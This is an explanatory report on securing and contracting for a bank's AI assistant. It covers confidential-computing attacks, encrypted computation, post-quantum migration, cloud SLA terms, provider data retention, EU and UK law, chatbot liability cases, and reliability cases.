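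A stolen attestation key does more damage than one compromised machine, because a thief can use it to sign false attestations on a computer with no protection. A user's device would accept them and send its prompt to that computer. TEE.fail also showed that a false attestation for the processor can undermine NVIDIA's protection for the attached GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. That is consistent with their documentation, and the attacks do require someone to open the server and control its software. But customers buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the machine, and that company can open its own servers. The hardware therefore protects the bank well against a hacker or a curious engineer working remotely, but much less against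 a determined operator or a government that can send people into the data centre.

The researchers didn't demonstrate the attacks on Apple's servers. The bank can reduce its risk by accepting attestations only from chips that the provider has registered at a known site, so a key stolen from a machine elsewhere is useless.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

With *homomorphic encryption*, the server computes on encrypted data and never has the key, so the method doesn't depend on trusted hardware. In a toy version, a bank wants a server to add £500 and £300 without learning either amount. The bank adds a secret number to each, 1,234 and 5,678, and sends 1,734 and 5,978. The server returns their sum, 7,712. The bank subtracts its two secret numbers and gets £800.

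Real schemes also allow multiplication, which is enough in principle to run a neural network. But each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, so the server has to refresh them regularly, which is slow. The server also has to replace some of the model's functions with approximations made of additions and multiplications.

In 2024 Moon and colleagues ran BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, on an encrypted text of 128 tokens. It took about ten minutes on one GPU, compared with a fraction of a second for unencrypted text. BERT only analyses text, whereas a chat model writes an answer one token at a time. If each token took ten minutes, an answer of 200 tokens would take 33 hours, and the bank's model is far larger than BERT. Researchers have since built faster systems, but they are still far too slow for a live conversation.

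This method suits small calculations that can wait, such as a fraud score that a bank computes overnight from another company's data. It offers the strongest assurance of any measure here, a mathematical proof that assumes certain problems are hard to solve and that the bank keeps its key safe.

### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

Almost every measure above works only if nobody can break the cryptography it uses. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to mathematical weaknesses in certain encryption methods now in use on the internet. Fixing programming errors won't remove these weaknesses, because they lie in the methods themselves.

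According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to these standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

The statement doesn't name the algorithms, describe the methods, give exact dates for the discoveries or indicate how much computing an attack would take. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, concludes that a collapse of cryptography is not imminent. The official warnings of 2 December differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant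 threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint notice, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the methods would help attackers first. It also means the bank can't tell which of its systems are affected, so the prudent course is to replace all the older public-key algorithms.

The new algorithms may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. His argument holds only if some of the mathematical problems underlying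 those algorithms withstand the scrutiny.

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and store it until there is a way to decrypt it. At the start of a TLS connection, two machines agree on a secret key, often with a method based on elliptic curves, and then encrypt the conversation with that key. The recording includes the messages they exchanged to agree on the key. Somebody who learns to break the key agreement in 2032 can use those messages to work out the key and read a conversation from 2026. The companies' assurance about an immediate threat doesn't cover later decryption.

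Suppose account records have to stay secret for ten years and the bank completes its switch in June 2027. Any attack that becomes practical before June 2037 would expose some records before their ten years are up. Deleting logs or arranging zero retention doesn't help, because the eavesdropper has their own copy.

Breaking a signature algorithm in 2032 wouldn't reveal an old conversation, but it would let an attacker forge attestations and pose as the provider from then on. The bank should therefore change its key agreement first. Many browsers and servers already support a *hybrid* method that combines an elliptic-curve key with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The bank should prioritize its link to the model's provider, because that link carries the records of every customer who uses the assistant.

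## What do contracts, standards and laws promise?

The bank can upgrade the encryption at its own end of the link, but at the provider's end it depends mostly on a contract. Outages are covered by the *service-level agreement* (SLA), in which the provider commits to a level of service and owes the customer something, usually a credit on later bills, if it falls short. An SLA covers only problems that fit its own definition of downtime, according to Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)*, so the definition matters as much as the promised uptime percentage.

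### Three definitions of downtime

The table draws on the published terms of three cloud companies that rent out AI models: AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, and Microsoft's terms (2025) for models it sells directly on Azure.

| | Monthly uptime promised | What counts against it | Credit, as a share of the month's bill |
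|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 99.9% in each region | The share of requests that return a 500 error, averaged over five-minute intervals | 10%; 25% below 99%; 100% below 95% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | The share of requests that return an error, averaged over minutes | 10%; 25% below 99% |
| Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | Periods of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of requests fail | 10%; 25% below 99%; 50% below 95% |

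Microsoft's figures come from the edition of December 2025, and Microsoft's *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services* now offers one from December 2026.

Suppose the bank sends requests at a steady rate and, for a whole month, all of them fail for four minutes in every hour, so service is down 6.7% of the time. AWS would credit the bank's entire bill and Microsoft a quarter of it. Google would owe nothing, because it ignores interruptions shorter than five minutes. But if 30% of requests failed for one hour, Google would count the full 60 minutes as downtime, while AWS and Microsoft would count the equivalent of 18 minutes.

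AWS and Microsoft also treat any interval in which a customer sends no requests as fully available. If the bank's circuit breaker stops calling a failed model, or the bank switches to its backup, most of the outage counts as available time. The bank can avoid this by sending the failed model one test request a minute until service returns.

All three companies exclude requests refused under a rate limit. AWS also excludes outages in which underlying software makes a model crash repeatedly or leaves it inoperable, a failure a bank would particularly want covered.

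Promises about speed also have gaps. For customers who reserve capacity, Google promises that Gemini 2.5 Pro will produce 60 tokens a second in 99% of five-minute intervals. It measures speed from the first visible token and uses the median answer. Google could therefore keep its promise even if a customer waited a minute for the first word and almost half of all answers were slower than 60 tokens a second.

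A bank that buys directly from a developer may be promised less. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* and *Scale Tier for API Customers* list 99.9% uptime for two premium services, but OpenAI commits to that only for customers with Enterprise agreements. Fast mode has no speed commitment for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, according to the *Fast mode FAQ*.

Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the availability of the standard service as "best-effort". If the Claude API had run all month at the 99.05% that Uptime Institute reported in spring 2026, any of the three cloud agreements would have entitled customers to a 10% credit, but the best-effort tier would not. Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, which "targets" 99.5% availability and doesn't cover the newest models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) also describes 99.5% as a target, for reserved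 capacity on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A target is a weaker assurance than an SLA because missing it doesn't oblige the provider to pay.

### What a day's outage costs

Suppose each of the bank's 2,000 daily conversations uses 5,000 tokens, at an invented price of £10 per million tokens. The model then costs £100 a day. If it is down for one whole day in a 30-day month, uptime is 96.7% and the bill is £2,900. Any of the three cloud companies would owe the bank 25% of that bill, or £725.

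On the day of the outage, staff take over all 2,000 conversations. At six minutes each, this takes 200 hours and costs £5,000 at £25 an hour. The credit covers about a seventh of that and includes nothing for a customer who missed a payment while waiting for a reply. The credit depends on the bill, not the damage, so it would halve if the price of tokens halved, even though the staff would cost the same.

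The bank has to claim the credit. Google allows 30 days, Microsoft 60 days from the incident, and AWS until the end of the second billing cycle after it. AWS and Google ask for logs that document the errors, so a bank that doesn't keep those logs can't claim. AWS credits normally pay only for future use of the same service, so they are worth little to a bank that leaves because of the outage. AWS and Google make credits the customer's only remedy when the provider misses the promised level of service.

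### A response, not a correct one

In all three agreements, a request succeeds if the server answers without an error code, however wrong the answer is.

Developers explicitly decline to promise that outputs are correct. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic does not warrant that its services or outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". It caps its liability at the previous 12 months' fees, about £36,500 for the bank in this example, and excludes liability for lost profits. It does agree to defend paying customers against claims that the model's outputs infringe intellectual property, and the cap doesn't apply to that commitment. OpenAI also leaves customers to judge whether an output is accurate.

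This position is defensible for a developer that has never seen the bank's overdraft terms. But Anthropic also requires its business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, so a bank that followed this strictly would have to ask people to check its assistant's answers about the bank's own fees.

The same terms let Anthropic end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic can also suspend access if one of its suppliers cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences.

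### Promises about data

Providers make firmer promises about how they use customers' data. Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on business customers' content. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opted in. Microsoft doesn't use customers' data to retrain the models it hosts, or share prompts and answers with the models' developers.

Retention terms differ by product and even by model. At OpenAI, zero retention requires the company's approval and doesn't cover every function. Files and fine-tuning jobs are stored until the customer deletes them, even when zero retention is on. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across several conversations without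 letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI still keeps images for review if its filters flag them as possible child abuse.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Its *API and data retention* requires data to be retained for 30 days unless the company expressly authorises otherwise. A bank can't avoid the rule by renting the models from a cloud company, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it wherever the models are offered. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company gave in to business customers on the requirement. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic now grants exceptions readily, but a bank should still get its exception in writing.

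Storage settings can also mislead. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS may keep data for safety review in Bedrock's default mode even if a customer switches storage off for a request. In the mode called "none", AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage.

### What European law requires

A contract binds only those who sign it. The bank's customers don't sign its contract with the model's provider, so their protection comes mainly from the law.

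Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering reliability, availability and confidentiality. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must cope with errors and faults, possibly through backups, and resist attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. The article sets no minimum figure for any of these requirements.

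An assistant that answers questions and refunds fees is probably not high-risk under the Act. But the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the assistant would become high-risk if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft. The bank could then count as the system's provider, even though it rents the model, because it gave the model that purpose.

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. For most listed uses, the provider will assess its own compliance before release, without an outside examiner.

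Developers of the most powerful general models have separate duties under the EU AI Act, including maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the bank's assistant because it handles personal data. Article 32 requires organisations to ensure the ongoing "confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience" of the systems that process such data, to restore access promptly after an incident, and to test their safeguards regularly. Britain kept this article after leaving the EU.

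Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account, so a leak doesn't automatically mean the bank broke the law. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, but it also held that the organisation has to prove its safeguards were appropriate. A bank that can't produce test results and access logs is therefore in a weak position, however good its safeguards were.

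The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks since January 2025 and governs their technology suppliers. A bank stays fully responsible for what it outsources. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period long enough for the bank to move elsewhere. Best-effort availability and 30 days' notice would hardly meet these requirements. A bank that made its assistant the main way to report stolen cards would therefore have to negotiate better terms or buy through a company that offers them.

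DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

The Air Canada case shows how a company can be liable for a chatbot it deploys. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

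In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts.

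In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make errors. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon learned it was false and never published it. The court found that, given the warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found neither negligence nor recoverable damages.

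The cases concern different areas of law, so they don't conflict. But someone who asks a bank's assistant about the bank's fees has much more reason to trust the answer than a journalist testing a general chatbot. The bank probably can't rely on the warning Anthropic wants it to pass on. If it has to compensate a customer, it will also struggle to recover the money from a developer that never promised correct answers.

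### Standards, and who checks them

When a law requires "appropriate" measures, engineers have to work out what those are. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard from December 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI. It grew out of a British code of practice that built on the 2023 guidelines. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Among other things, developers have to keep track of their models, data and prompts, document changes, test security before release and supply hashes so that others can check model files. Operators have to keep logs and watch for unusual behaviour.

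In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of a *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. It applies NIST's general security framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. Pan and colleagues describe a further draft on evaluation, in which testers state their objectives, build tests for the specific context, take measurements and then question the evidence they produced.

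All of these standards are voluntary, and NIST doesn't inspect anyone. A bank can write a standard into its contract and demand proof of compliance, or look for a supplier with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outside auditors issue that certificate after examining how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and deals with incidents. A company could therefore pass even if its model misstated a tenth of all fees.

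### The reliability case

None of these documents connects a particular claim about the bank's assistant to the evidence for it. A *reliability case* does. It is a written argument that links a reliability claim to the measurements, tests and monitoring that support it, and states their limits. Since such evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, the case also has to name the events that call for new tests. Part of the bank's might look like this:

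| Claim | Evidence | Expires when |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds £50 | Proof about the code that checks payments | Anyone changes that code or adds another way to pay |
| Serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without one | The model, system prompt, fee documents or mix of customers changes |
| Cashiers can't retrieve fraud reports | Tests of the search software and a review of access lists | The bank changes the software or the lists |
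| Complete answers arrive within ten seconds for 99% of requests | The bank's own logs for the past 90 days | The bank changes provider, or traffic grows beyond the level in the logs |

Pan and colleagues analyzed a case of this kind using records from self-driving cars in California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, cars from four companies left autonomous mode 479 times. For Waymo, the rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, and under a simple model this looked like weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model assumed. Once the researchers allowed for this, they couldn't distinguish the fall from no change. The bank would have to make the same allowance, because its assistant's failures also come in clusters.

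Critics of such documents fear that people will write them instead of making the system safe. Their best example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an older kind of document similar to the reliability case. It was meant to find this kind of danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left open more than 40% of the hazards they identified.

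A team building an AI system may be tempted in the same way. If it has to show 3,000 conversations without a serious failure, it can choose easy conversations or define "serious failure" so narrowly that hardly anything qualifies. If the provider assesses itself, as it will for most high-risk uses under the AI Act, outsiders may not notice this before release.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing it away. These are good proposals as long as somebody has a reason to look for flaws in the argument. The bank could give its draft to a team that had no part in building the assistant, let that team choose the test conversations, and judge the team by the faults it finds. The bank could also require a named manager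 to sign the case again after every change on the expiry list, and switch off automatic refunds until the manager has signed.
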